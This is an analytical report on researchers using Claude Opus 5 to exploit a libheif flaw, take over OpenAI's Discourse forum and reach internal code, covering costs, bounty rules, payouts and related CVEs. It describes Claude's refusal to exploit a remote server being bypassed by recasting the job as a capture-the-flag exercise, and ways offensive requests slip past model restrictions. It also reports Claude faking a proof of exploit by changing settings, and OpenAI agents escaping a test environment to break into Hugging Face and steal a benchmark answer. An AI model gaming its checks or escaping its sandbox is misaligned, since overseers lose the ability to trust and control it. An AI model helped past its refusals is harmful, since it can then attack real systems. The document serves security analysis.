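Finding a memory flaw mostly involves reading code, but exploiting it requires making the program do something precise without knowing exactly how its memory is arranged. Bradbury reports that the team could not get Opus 4.8 to produce a reliable exploit for the default version of Discourse. An exploit that worked only on an unusual installation, or only occasionally, would have been of limited use against a live forum.

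Anthropic released Opus 5 while the researchers were stuck. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new AI models, wrote about the release on 24 July. Bradbury reports that the researchers then had a working exploit overnight. This fits their own timeline, since they say they gained control of the server in the early hours of 25 July (UTC).

Opus 5 succeeded where Opus 4.8 had failed, but it started with an advantage. By the time the team used Opus 5, they already knew where the flaw was and had presumably learned something from the failed attempts. A fair comparison would give both models the same notes, tools and budget. Perhaps Opus 4.8 would have succeeded with another week.

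I would still guess that the model, rather than one more night of human effort, made most of the difference. But that guess needs support from controlled tests, which I discuss below.

How much the researchers guided Opus 5 is harder to judge. "Overnight" suggests that it worked unsupervised for long stretches, but a researcher could still have been redirecting it regularly. Johnson reports that in the wider research, an attacker first had to work out which version the target was running and then tailor the pictures to it, and that some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. A model can do most of that repetitive work, but someone still has to notice if it is repeating something that will never succeed.

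### What "under 72 hours" measures

The 72-hour claim is consistent with the researchers' published timeline. They started on 23 July, though they don't give an hour, and stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July. Even if they started at midnight in India, they would have finished in about 69 hours.

That timeline labels the takeover of the server on 25 July "Initial Finding", so Johnson dates the discovery of the flaw to that day. If that date were right, the team would have reached OpenAI's code in less than eleven hours, and it would be odd to describe that as "under 72 hours".

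The team spent most of its time, about two days, on the image flaw. Getting from the forum server to the pull request then took between seven and a half and ten and a half hours, including the time spent writing and submitting a report. The two days are in line with Hacktron's later experience. Johnson quotes its estimate that, with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, developing an exploit for libheif took roughly one to three days from the first probe.

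The figure leaves out the months of earlier research. A team that started on 23 July with no knowledge of OpenAI's services would have had no particular reason to attack a help forum. The figure also depends on some lucky timing, since Opus 5 came out on the second day. If Anthropic had released it in August, the same people might have needed weeks, or might have given up on libheif and tried something else.

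The short figure is still more relevant to a defender in some ways, because an attacker can do the background research quietly, months ahead, mostly by reading public material and using the service like any customer. OpenAI would have had little chance to notice anything before 23 July, and less than three days to do so after that.

### What the $3,000 covers

Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that the team spent under $3,000 on AI tokens. AI companies charge by the number of tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kanchwala doesn't say whether the total includes the unsuccessful attempts with Opus 4.8 or any use of AI in the earlier months.

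The $3,000 could have paid for up to 3 billion tokens, far more text than anyone could check by hand. That estimate assumes the work on the forum cost about $1 per million tokens overall, as an earlier Hacktron experiment with Claude did. SecurityWeek lists higher prices for Opus 5, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the same as for Opus 4.8. At those rates, $3,000 would pay for at most 600 million tokens. The overall rate can be much lower because a model working on a long task constantly rereads the same material, and AI companies charge much less for rereading.

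The bill doesn't include the researchers' time. When Hacktron estimated the cost of that earlier experiment, it suggested adding $4,000 for about 20 hours of Pedhapati's work, or $200 an hour. At that rate, three people working 15 hours each would cost $9,000, three times the maximum token bill. The 15 hours is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a three-day attack, and it doesn't count the months before.

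The $3,000 is the cost of an attempt that worked. A team that spends months looking at AI companies will usually pursue some ideas that fail, and an attacker would have to budget for those too.

Anthropic has published an experiment that does include the cost of failed searches. It had AI agents look for flaws in 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The agents worked in a simulation, so no one lost money. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5 both found two new flaws, and their exploits would have brought in $3,694. For GPT-5, the whole search cost $3,476 in model use, which is $1.22 per contract but $1,738 per flaw found, because most searches found nothing. Smart contracts are short and self-contained, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of searching a system like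 OpenAI's.

### Hacktron's Chrome experiments

Hacktron had already measured how much help Claude needed to write an exploit. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (April 2026), Pedhapati describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of the Chrome browser inside Discord, a chat program. That copy was nine major versions out of date. Claude had to build a working exploit from flaws that Chrome's developers had already fixed, and show that it worked by opening the computer's calculator, the customary harmless proof.

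The attempt succeeded after a week. By then Claude had gone through 22 sessions and 27 failed approaches, and had used 2.3 billion tokens at a cost of $2,283. Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting Claude out of dead ends.

He says he never used the debugging tool himself and never explained how to exploit anything. He recognized when Claude was repeating itself without making progress, ended hopeless sessions and suggested better targets. After many wasted sessions, he stopped letting Claude choose the flaw and picked one he judged workable. Claude could not exploit one flaw that he knew how to exploit, and neither of them could exploit another.

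Pedhapati complained that Claude guessed instead of checking, forgot what it had already tried and seldom recovered by itself once stuck. It once changed the program's settings so that it could open the calculator without a real exploit. When Claude got stuck on something Pedhapati didn't understand either, he had to learn it first, which was among the most time-consuming parts of the job.

The experiment also stopped short of a complete attack on Discord's users. An attacker would have needed one more flaw, in Discord's website, to deliver the exploit. The headline of Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* gives only the token cost, but the article also gives the total of about $6,283 with Pedhapati's time included.

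About three months later, Pedhapati tried again with newer models, as he describes in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Medium and Ultra settings, and xAI's Grok 4.5 the source code of a recent version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. He asked them to study the developers' security fixes and build an exploit in three stages.

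Sol Ultra finished in three days, at a cost of $1,596.89. He stopped the other two, which had made some progress but then kept returning to approaches that had already failed. Sol Ultra divided the work among 74 sub-agents, which are further copies of the model. He reports giving it only "limited nudges", and most of the problems on his April list did not come up.

| | Chrome, April | Chrome, about July | OpenAI's forum |
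|---|---|---|---|
| Model that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Claude Opus 5 |
| Time | A week | Three days | About two days to control the server |
| Tokens | 2.3 billion | 2.1 billion | Not reported |
| Cost of tokens | $2,283 | $1,597 | Under $3,000 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges" | Three researchers, hours not reported |

The two Chrome tests used similar numbers of tokens, and the cost fell by less than a third. Human effort fell much more, from 20 hours of supervision to a few nudges. These are single runs on different versions of Chrome, chosen and judged by the same person, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. But the drop in supervision is big enough that it probably reflects a real improvement.

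In all the tests, as in the forum attack, the developers had already changed the faulty code, which gave the models a strong hint about where to look. The results don't show how well the same models would exploit a flaw in code that the developers had not changed.

### What the benchmarks add

Security researcher Sean Heelan reported in January 2026 that AI agents had written over 40 exploits across six scenarios. That is better evidence than a single success, because Heelan varied the conditions and the agents kept succeeding. However, the target was a small JavaScript engine, much simpler than the one in Chrome.

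ExploitGym, a benchmark made from real vulnerabilities, compares models on the same tasks. In its main results, which Willison quotes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15.

Such gaps between models make the story of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 more believable, because they show that a new release can make a hopeless task routine. But Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. Its testers found that it often ended its attempts early, after forming a judgment about the flaw, and that it cost much less to run. Because it stopped early, its score may understate what it can do.

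Opus 4.6 was in the group that solved fewer than 15 tasks, but it built the Chrome exploit in April with Pedhapati guiding it. An expert may still get a serious exploit out of a model that scores low on its own, so a defender who relied on such scores would have underestimated Hacktron.

Pedhapati also shows results from another benchmark, ExploitBench, on which scores rise as testers spend more on each model. He thinks this is because exploit development has many intermediate goals that a model can check, so it can keep what works and discard the rest. If he is right, a large budget could make up for a good deal of missing skill, at least in exploit development.

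Finding flaws may depend less on having the newest model. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* summarizes a test of the firm's own scanning system, in which running smaller models repeatedly could find more flaws for the money than using larger ones. Hacktron sells that system, so it has a commercial interest in this result. However, the result matches what happened with the forum, where the older Claude found the flaw but the exploit came only with the newer one.

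### What Anthropic allows

Opus 5 seemed unlikely to succeed at this. Willison wrote on the day of its release that it was better at finding vulnerabilities but that Anthropic had deliberately not trained it to exploit them. Anthropic also restricted its use. According to the AI newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Anthropic allows everyday defensive work, such as scanning source code for flaws. Requests that look offensive, such as writing an exploit or attacking a network, trigger a "fallback", which generally means that a different model handles them.

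Asking Opus 4.8 to inspect libheif is clearly the kind of work that Anthropic wants to permit. Having Opus 5 build an exploit sounds like the kind that should have triggered the fallback, and there are several possible explanations for why it didn't stop them:

- Anthropic might have relaxed the restrictions for Hacktron as a security firm.
- The requests might not have looked offensive. Much of the work of building an exploit consists of debugging a crash, which programmers do every day for innocent reasons.
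- The fallback might have happened for some requests without mattering much, if Opus 5 could still do the difficult parts.

The first would be the most reassuring for Anthropic, but the evidence for it is weak. claudenews (2026), in *Claude Helping Break Into OpenAI Feels More Like a Warning Shot*, writes that the researchers were allowed to use Claude "in an approved security context". This is a commentator's paraphrase of an unnamed news article. The phrase could mean that Anthropic gave special permission, or only that security research is a permitted use.

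Hacktron doesn't seem to have had Anthropic's most capable model. In April, Pedhapati was still writing about what he would do "when I get access to Mythos". SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was withholding the later Mythos 5 from general release when Opus 5 came out. The researchers credit their success to Opus 5, which any customer could buy. It is unknown whether they used it under the same restrictions as other customers.

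Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the case, though a short statement could settle whether Hacktron had an exemption from the restrictions. If it did, the restrictions may still hold back most attackers, but if it had an ordinary account, they failed to stop a complete exploit within about a day of the model's release.

Leaving exploit writing out of a model's training offers only limited protection, because writing exploits draws on skills that Anthropic wants Claude to have, such as understanding unfamiliar code and persisting with a hard bug.

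### Whether a novice could have done it

*Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, said anyone could use these tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. That subscription price is much lower than the team's token bill. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a subscription can include more use than the same money buys at the listed price per token.

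"Anyone" is too broad, because the researchers were already skilled. Pedhapati had also worked as a senior auditor at Cure53, a well-known security testing firm, and had founded a security consultancy. His team at Hacktron earned $170,000 from the web company Vercel for getting past its defences against a single flaw. Hacktron also lists earlier work on Supabase, Palo Alto and PostHog. The team could have attempted the whole attack without AI, although it would probably have taken them much longer.

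The researchers' experience mattered most in the steps where Claude seems to have contributed least. A novice with the same subscription would probably have asked Claude to attack OpenAI's main products, or Discourse's own code, and failed. The same novice, if told to check libheif in the Discourse image, might have done much better.

In April, Hacktron's Pedhapati predicted that "any script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who uses other people's tools, would eventually be able to break into unpatched software. But later in the same post he wrote that the real gain goes to "the small, capable team", because one skilled person can supervise several sessions at once. After the GPT-5.6 test, he still thought professionals were relevant, but expected them to spend their time directing models and exploring ideas with them. The attack on OpenAI looks very much like the work of the kind of team he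 described.

The best evidence that models may soon need less direction comes from a different break-in. Сизов recounts that OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hacktron's analysis, the model was trying to solve an ExploitGym task and used two previously unknown flaws to steal the answer. Nobody had picked Hugging Face as a target for it, whereas the researchers chose the target themselves in the attack on OpenAI.

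## The report to OpenAI, the fix and the bounty

OpenAI fixed its sign-on flaw on the same day that the researchers reported it. rootxharsh and colleagues give these dates and times, in UTC:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers took control of the forum server |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They filed their first report with OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They entered employee accounts, opened the pull request, updated the report and stopped all testing |
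| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the flaw on its side |
| 25 July, hour not given | They reported the image flaw to Discourse |
| 26 July | Discourse replied |
| 27 July | Discourse had a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse published its advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved |
| 13 September | Date on Hacktron's public account |

The first report reached OpenAI between 1 and 3 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco, which is seven hours behind UTC in July, and OpenAI confirmed the fix shortly before 4 p.m. that day. The commonly cited figure of 14 hours runs from the report to the confirmation, so the repair itself may have taken less time. This was fast for a weekend, especially for a change to a login service, where a mistake can lock out every customer.

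Discourse took about two days longer. The researchers reported the image flaw through Discourse's bounty programme on HackerOne. Until Discourse patched the forums it hosts, anyone else who knew about the flaw could still have taken over OpenAI's forum, but could no longer have used it to get into ChatGPT accounts.

### Entering employee accounts after the report

According to their own timeline, the researchers entered employee accounts at least three and a half hours after they filed the first report. Some press coverage reverses this order. The Express Tribune, in a story from the news agency Anadolu, says they accessed OpenAI's code before filing the report. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, gets the order right but places the events in June.

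The researchers say they had already confirmed the flaw's effect on other OpenAI products before they filed the report. They don't say how, though they could have used their own ChatGPT accounts. So OpenAI already had a report of a serious flaw when the researchers went on to show how much damage it could do.

Security researchers have good reasons to want such proof. Most incoming reports are about small problems, and the people who sort them have to decide which ones need an engineer urgently. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that, as of spring 2026, OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 417 bugs, with an average payment of $590.95 over three months. Someone reading quickly might underrate a report that a help forum could lead to other accounts, but would be much less likely to underrate a pull request in the company's private repository.

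OpenAI says that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate a bug, see when an attacker can exploit it, and understand its impact (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The company has paid more for high-quality reports since November.

The researchers could have proved the impact without using a stranger's account. They could have logged in to the forum with a second ChatGPT account of their own, taken over that account from the forum server, and had its Codex open a pull request in a private repository they owned. That would have demonstrated everything except that an OpenAI employee had connected Codex to the company's code, and OpenAI could have checked that itself.

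Entering an employee's account also does some harm even when the intruder behaves well. The employee's conversations and connected services are private, and the company has to check its records afterwards to find out whether the intruder really looked at nothing. In this case, the account also led to valuable material. Deutscher relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

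The pull request probably added little to what OpenAI needed to know to fix the flaw. It may have sped up the fix, but the researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI on X at about the same time, and the sources don't show whether the first report, the pull request or the messages prompted the engineers to act. The researchers could also have waited a few hours for people in San Francisco to wake up, then asked for permission to go further.

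Hacktron also stood to gain more publicity by continuing, which may or may not have influenced its decision. Reaching OpenAI's internal code is a much better story for a young security firm than finding a flaw in a forum login.

### What OpenAI's rules allowed

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means well. Bug bounty programmes deal with this through safe harbor, a company's promise to treat testing within its rules as authorized and not to take legal action over it. Researchers who break the rules may lose that protection as well as the reward.

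In its disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to its bounty page for the detailed rules. Most published summaries of those rules date from the programme's launch in April 2023, and OpenAI may have changed some details since. Fortune (2023) described an overview of about 2,500 words with ten rules of engagement, in which some paragraphs began with a warning in capital letters not to skim them.

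According to Programmer DD, in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, testers had to stay within the systems in scope and use only their own accounts. If they found other people's data, they had to stop and report it. SiliconANGLE (2023) adds that they had to report flaws, respect privacy, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized disclosure. OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used threats or extortion.

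In March 2026 OpenAI started a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which covers ways to misuse its AI products that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Its rule about accounts is more explicit than the earlier programme's. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that testers may use only their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk.

That test-account requirement may not have applied to Hacktron, because OpenAI directs reports about access beyond a user's permissions to the older security programme, and Hacktron's flaw was of that kind. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the new programme has the same rules as the older one plus several additions, and the requirement could be one of them. But it is close to the 2023 rule about using only your own accounts, so OpenAI is unlikely to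 have become more relaxed about which accounts researchers use.

The researchers stopped on their own and told OpenAI about the flaw within two to five hours of taking over the forum. No source reports that they made threats or demands. But the forum was out of scope, and the accounts they reached belonged to employees. If the 2023 rules still applied in July 2026, the researchers broke at least two of them, and OpenAI could probably have refused them safe harbor.

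No source reports that OpenAI gave permission in advance or that either company took legal action afterwards. Avoiding legal action depended on goodwill, so other researchers can't count on it. A company that was more embarrassed, or that doubted the researchers' account of what they had looked at, might have involved its lawyers.

OpenAI could not have given complete protection anyway, because the forum server belonged to Discourse and only Discourse could authorize an attack on it. Plumb reports that the researchers first had Claude attack their own forum, which Discourse also hosted, and that Claude succeeded after four hours. Claude had initially refused to write an exploit for a remote server, so they set the task up as a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking game in which players break into a system prepared for them.

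Before they touched OpenAI's forum, the researchers had already shown that the image flaw worked on a forum hosted by Discourse. They could have reported it to Discourse at that point without involving any of OpenAI's users. But OpenAI's sign-on flaw, which they only suspected, might then have stayed open for someone else to use from another connected service. That risk is the best argument for what they did next, but it also supports telling OpenAI about the suspicion first and asking to test it together.

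### Why the forum was out of scope

When OpenAI paid the award, it wrote that its bounty programme "explicitly excluded" testing against the Discourse-hosted forum. The researchers submitted their report through the programme, but their attack on the forum was outside its scope, so *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) is only partly right to call the effort "part of a bug-hunting program".

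When the programme launched, a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program* asked for the forum to go on the out-of-scope list. The user noted that the forum runs on Discourse, complained of junk posts over the previous 24 hours, and suggested reporting bugs in the forum software separately. The thread doesn't show when OpenAI added the exclusion.

There are sensible reasons to exclude the server from OpenAI's bounty. It isn't OpenAI's, and a careless test could disrupt a supplier that never agreed to be tested. Discourse has its own bounty programme, so researchers can report flaws in its software directly to the people who can fix them. OpenAI would also set a bad example if it paid for attacks on systems it had told people to leave alone.

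When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme, it accepted reports about its corporate accounts with third parties, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. ITPro notes that Microsoft has since extended its own bounty programme to third-party code. Both examples show that a company can pay for findings about things it didn't build, though neither gives researchers permission to break into a supplier's server.

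The exclusion gave honest testers a reason to stay away from the forum, where the login flaw mattered most, but it wouldn't deter criminals, who don't follow scope rules. OpenAI could have forbidden attacks on Discourse's server and still invited people to test the login connection. For example, it could have offered testers a dummy forum with the same login button and no other people's accounts.

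OpenAI paid only for "the OpenAI-side finding", so it could reward useful information without approving of how the researchers got it. This seems a reasonable compromise, since paying nothing might have discouraged the next person from reporting such a flaw, and paying for the whole chain would have given others a reason to attack OpenAI's suppliers.

### Whether $6,500 was too little

The payment looks small for a flaw that exposed employee accounts and a way into private code. Jaiswal had earned far more for single finds at Meta and Apple. After the team's token bill of up to $3,000, at least $3,500 was left. At $200 an hour, the rate Hacktron has used for Pedhapati's time, that would pay for about 17 hours of work, shared among three people who had been studying AI companies for months. In its post, Hacktron mentions the sum right after thanking OpenAI for its "attention to detail and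 fast resolution", and doesn't complain about it there.

A fairer test is what OpenAI was offering at the time. The published scale has changed several times:

| Date | Usual reward for one flaw | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $200 to $6,500 | $20,000 |
| March to April 2025 | $400 to $13,000 for access-control flaws, as a promotion | $100,000 |
| November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |

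The figures for 2023 are from TechTarget, and those for 2026 are from Pogorelec. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that the maximum rose in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) describes the promotion, which ran for about five weeks.

Hacktron's award is exactly the top of the usual range from 2023. That range probably still applied in the summer of 2026. The 2025 promotion offered exactly twice as much at both ends, so the usual range probably hadn't changed by then. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A rise in the top for a critical flaw from $6,500 to $30,000, or 4.6 times its old level, would be consistent with that.

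So OpenAI most likely gave Hacktron the highest ordinary reward available, about 11 times the average payment that Quinn reports and more than the $5,000 Hacktron received for the flaw in the Atlas browser. The programme had separate reward tiers for different kinds of target, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Some tiers may have had a lower ceiling, but $6,500 would still be a top reward.

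It is harder to explain why OpenAI didn't treat the flaw as exceptional, which would have allowed it to pay up to $100,000. If Hacktron is right that the flaw exposed everyone who logged in to the forum, few flaws in a consumer service are worse, and the case for paying more is strong.

OpenAI could reply that the sign-on flaw was useless by itself, because an attacker first had to control a service connected to the login system. Security teams normally rate a flaw lower when it depends on an earlier break-in. OpenAI had decided not to reward the break-in at Discourse, so it would have been valuing only the second half of the attack. This is consistent, but it seems to undervalue the finding, since a login system is supposed to keep such a break-in from spreading.

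OpenAI has not published its reasoning, but the safest guess is that the award followed the ordinary scale, and that the scale was low for a company of its size.

The size of the award also depended heavily on timing. During the 2025 promotion, the same flaw might have earned $13,000 if OpenAI had classed it as an access-control problem. Under the November 2026 scale, it might have earned $30,000 before any bonus. OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's award was about two months old by then. If OpenAI had taken five weeks longer to decide, Hacktron would probably have received several times as much.

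### Publication and OpenAI's public statements

Hacktron's account is dated 50 days after the report and 12 days after the award. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI aims to authorize publication within 90 days. OpenAI's request to remove the link to the pull request suggests that it saw the text beforehand and agreed to the rest.

Some researchers objected to OpenAI's confidentiality rule from the start. In 2023 Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the rule was "shortsighted" because the best researchers won't agree to stay silent for a payment they might not get. She also argued that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix.

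In this case OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the public learned of it. But Hacktron published very little about the sign-on flaw, perhaps because of the rule or because OpenAI asked for discretion, as it did over the link. Either way, other companies that run a shared login know that OpenAI made a serious mistake but can't check whether they have made the same one.

OpenAI has said little in public. Its fullest known statement is the comment on the award, which covers money and scope but not the flaw. Sputnik's *White Hat Hackers Breached OpenAI Using Anthropic's Software* (2026) says the *Financial Times* cited OpenAI when it reported the access on 18 September. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarizing another paper's story, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is right, OpenAI confirmed to at least one newspaper that outsiders had reached its internal data.

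### The changes in November

OpenAI announced three measures in early November that relate to problems like the one Hacktron found. No source says that the July report caused any of them.

On 2 November, OpenAI said it was planning its next security sprint, a short period in which many people focus on finding and fixing weaknesses. Researchers from Cathedral, a security startup that had recently got into Anthropic's business systems, will work with OpenAI's teams and use its models to test its defences. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", though his company is now OpenAI's partner.

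The sprint continues work that OpenAI had already begun. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, published before Hacktron's post, describes an earlier sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest cybersecurity models to find, confirm and fix flaws across OpenAI. It also describes a permanent version of that sprint, the Defense Factory. So public embarrassment over the forum can't have started this work. But OpenAI had known privately about the intrusion since July, and the intrusion may have affected the company's later plans.

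The higher bounties came at almost the same time. Besides the new ranges, Pogorelec describes a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers, and short campaigns with separate money for testing new features. The $172,000 figure is what a researcher could earn for an exceptional critical flaw with every bonus added. The largest basic reward is still $100,000, so most of the rise is in the smaller rewards, where far more researchers will benefit.

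These changes should attract more skilled people, and the loyalty scheme gives them a reason to stay. But a higher reward doesn't help much if the weakness is on a system that nobody is allowed to test. The reports on the November changes don't mention any change to the forum's exclusion.

The partnership with Hacktron addresses that gap more directly. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI announced it on 6 November, separately from the sprint with Cathedral, and that Hacktron will assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. The forum's login button, which Hacktron got through, was one such connection.

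Hacktron gets access to OpenAI's models for security work through Daybreak Red. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders more freedom to use its models for this work. It has two tiers, Blue for common defensive tasks and Red for access to specialized models (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*).

Ticong explains that the programme addresses the difficulty of telling honest security work from the activity that developers train models to refuse, since the two can look identical. Hacktron had run into this problem with Claude in July. With approved access, a firm can say openly what it is doing, and the model's supplier knows who is asking. This is better than relying on a model to judge intent from the wording of a request.

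The partnership makes Hacktron a less independent critic of OpenAI. This doesn't affect its account of the intrusion, which it published beforehand, but readers should keep the partnership in mind when reading its future comments on OpenAI's security.

OpenAI can let Hacktron test OpenAI's side of a connection to a supplier, but it still can't give permission to attack the supplier. OpenAI's March rules for the safety programme require people who test MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, to respect the terms of any third party involved. To repeat July's attack with everyone's permission, Hacktron would need an agreement with Discourse as well.

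## The same image library in other companies' products

After the intrusion at OpenAI, Hacktron looked for other products that decode images with libheif. It published the results on 17 September under the name HEIF Heist, with claims about Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js as well as Discourse. Sudhanshu Rajbhar, a fourth Hacktron researcher, joined the three who had attacked the forum. Hacktron calls the work a "multi-month investigation", but says it began after the report to Discourse on 25 July, less than two months before publication. "Heist" refers to stealing data from a server's memory, which may be possible even when an attacker can't run commands on the server.

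Hacktron explains that the name HEIF Heist covers many flaws in several versions of libheif, and in libde265, a library that decodes the compressed picture data inside HEIC files. Installing a fix for one of these flaws therefore doesn't necessarily protect someone from the rest. Some descriptions make HEIF Heist sound like a single flaw. Johnson calls it a vulnerability that has since been patched, and Hacktron, on the same page as its explanation, heads its list of affected products "A bug that could have allowed us to".

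### How the library gets into unrelated products

Most programmers who use libheif get it with a tool they chose for resizing or converting images. Discourse used one such tool, ImageMagick. Two others are libvips and sharp, a JavaScript package built on libvips.

Next.js, Vercel's tool for building websites, uses libheif indirectly, through two other libraries. Next.js can shrink a site's pictures to suit each visitor's screen. It does this with sharp, which uses libvips, which uses libheif to read AVIF files.

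A server's copy of libheif can come from different places, and each needs its own update. Debian or Ubuntu may supply it as a package, which ordinary system updates replace. Sharp usually includes its own prebuilt copy, which those updates don't touch. Docker Scout's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c* reproduces a notice in which sharp's maintainers say most people rely on the prebuilt version and tell them to install sharp 0.35.4 to get a repaired libheif. If the copy is in a container image, like Discourse's, the image must be rebuilt. One server can easily hold two copies, so an administrator who updates only the system's packages may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

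### What Hacktron claims and who has confirmed it

Three of the five makers have published fixes that Hacktron links to its research. Discourse did so in July. *August 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) announces the fix for Next.js, and GitHub's *Enterprise Server 3.21 release notes* (2026) announce the one for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. Hacktron is the only source for the claims about Slack and Meta.

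| Product | Access claimed | Login needed? | Confirmed by | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Running commands, which allows files to leak | Not stated | Not known (Hacktron links to a video) | Not known |
| Meta's "core product suite" | Running commands through an image upload | Not stated | Not known (Hacktron links to a libheif advisory) | Not known |
| GitHub Enterprise Server (CVE-2026-19118) | Running commands | Yes, with write access to a repository | GitHub, which doesn't mention libheif | 1 September 2026 |
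| Next.js | Running commands | No | The Next.js team | 25 August 2026 |
| Discourse | Running commands | Yes | Discourse | Fix ready 27 July 2026, advisory 28 July |

Hacktron's list describes what its researchers could have done, which may be more than they did. The entry for OpenAI reads "Dump of OpenAI private repositories", although the team says it opened one pull request and stopped. The entries for Slack and Meta probably need the same caution. The severity also depends greatly on which server the researchers reached. A company as large as Meta may well convert pictures on machines that do nothing else, and running commands on one of those would be much less serious than reaching people's accounts.

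According to one entry, which conceals the company's name, Hacktron could have leaked users' tokens and "AWS access tokens", which are credentials for Amazon's cloud service. The company probably rents servers from Amazon and had its own credentials in the memory that leaked, though Johnson's summary could give the impression that Amazon itself was affected.

GitHub's account of its flaw differs from Hacktron's. GitHub describes a race condition in which an attacker could swap an uploaded file for another after the server had checked it but before the server processed it. GitHub's notes mention neither images nor Hacktron. The two accounts would be consistent if GitHub's check normally kept HEIF pictures away from the decoder and the swap got one past it, but that is a guess. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19118* rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and adds that the attacker had to time the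 uploads precisely. The attacker also needed permission to change a repository, so the main danger was from a company's own staff or someone who had taken over an employee's account.

The Next.js flaw is the most worrying of those with a confirmed fix, because any visitor could attempt the attack. But it affects fewer sites than the name Next.js suggests. The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) points out that Next.js converts pictures to AVIF only if a site's developers have switched that on, and that the sites Vercel hosts were protected without an upgrade. (The Windows flaw in that headline has nothing to do with images.)

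### Older flaws and a new one

Some of the flaws that Hacktron used were already public and had fixes, but those fixes hadn't reached every product. Others were unknown until Hacktron found them, so even a company that installed every update would have been exposed.

CVE-2026-84383, the flaw behind the Next.js fix, is the clearest example of a new flaw. libheif's developers credit rootxharsh, Jaiswal's online handle, with finding it. A specially made file could make libheif store two sets of transparency data with different precision, reserve memory for the smaller one, and then write the larger one into that memory. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) lists its severity as 9.8 and the affected versions as those from 1.22.0 until the fix in 1.23.2.

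| Flaw | Effect | Affected versions of libheif | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32741 | Writes past the end of a block of memory | Up to 1.21.2 | 1.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-47247 | Leaks the server's memory into the converted picture | Before 1.22.0 | 1.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-84383 | Writes past the end of a block of memory | 1.22.0 to 1.23.1 | 1.23.2 |

The libheif version that fixed the older flaws was also the first to contain a new one, CVE-2026-84383. Anyone who installed the newest version over the summer traded several known flaws for one that almost nobody knew about. Updating was still the right decision, because attackers could read about the known flaws. The researchers can't have used CVE-2026-84383 against OpenAI, because the forum reportedly ran version 1.19.7, which was too old to contain it. Debian's regular packages were also too old.

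The Hacker News gives a wider range, saying that every version up to 1.23.1 has the flaw. Its article appeared on 27 August, three weeks before the CVE record, so the record's narrower range is probably a later correction.

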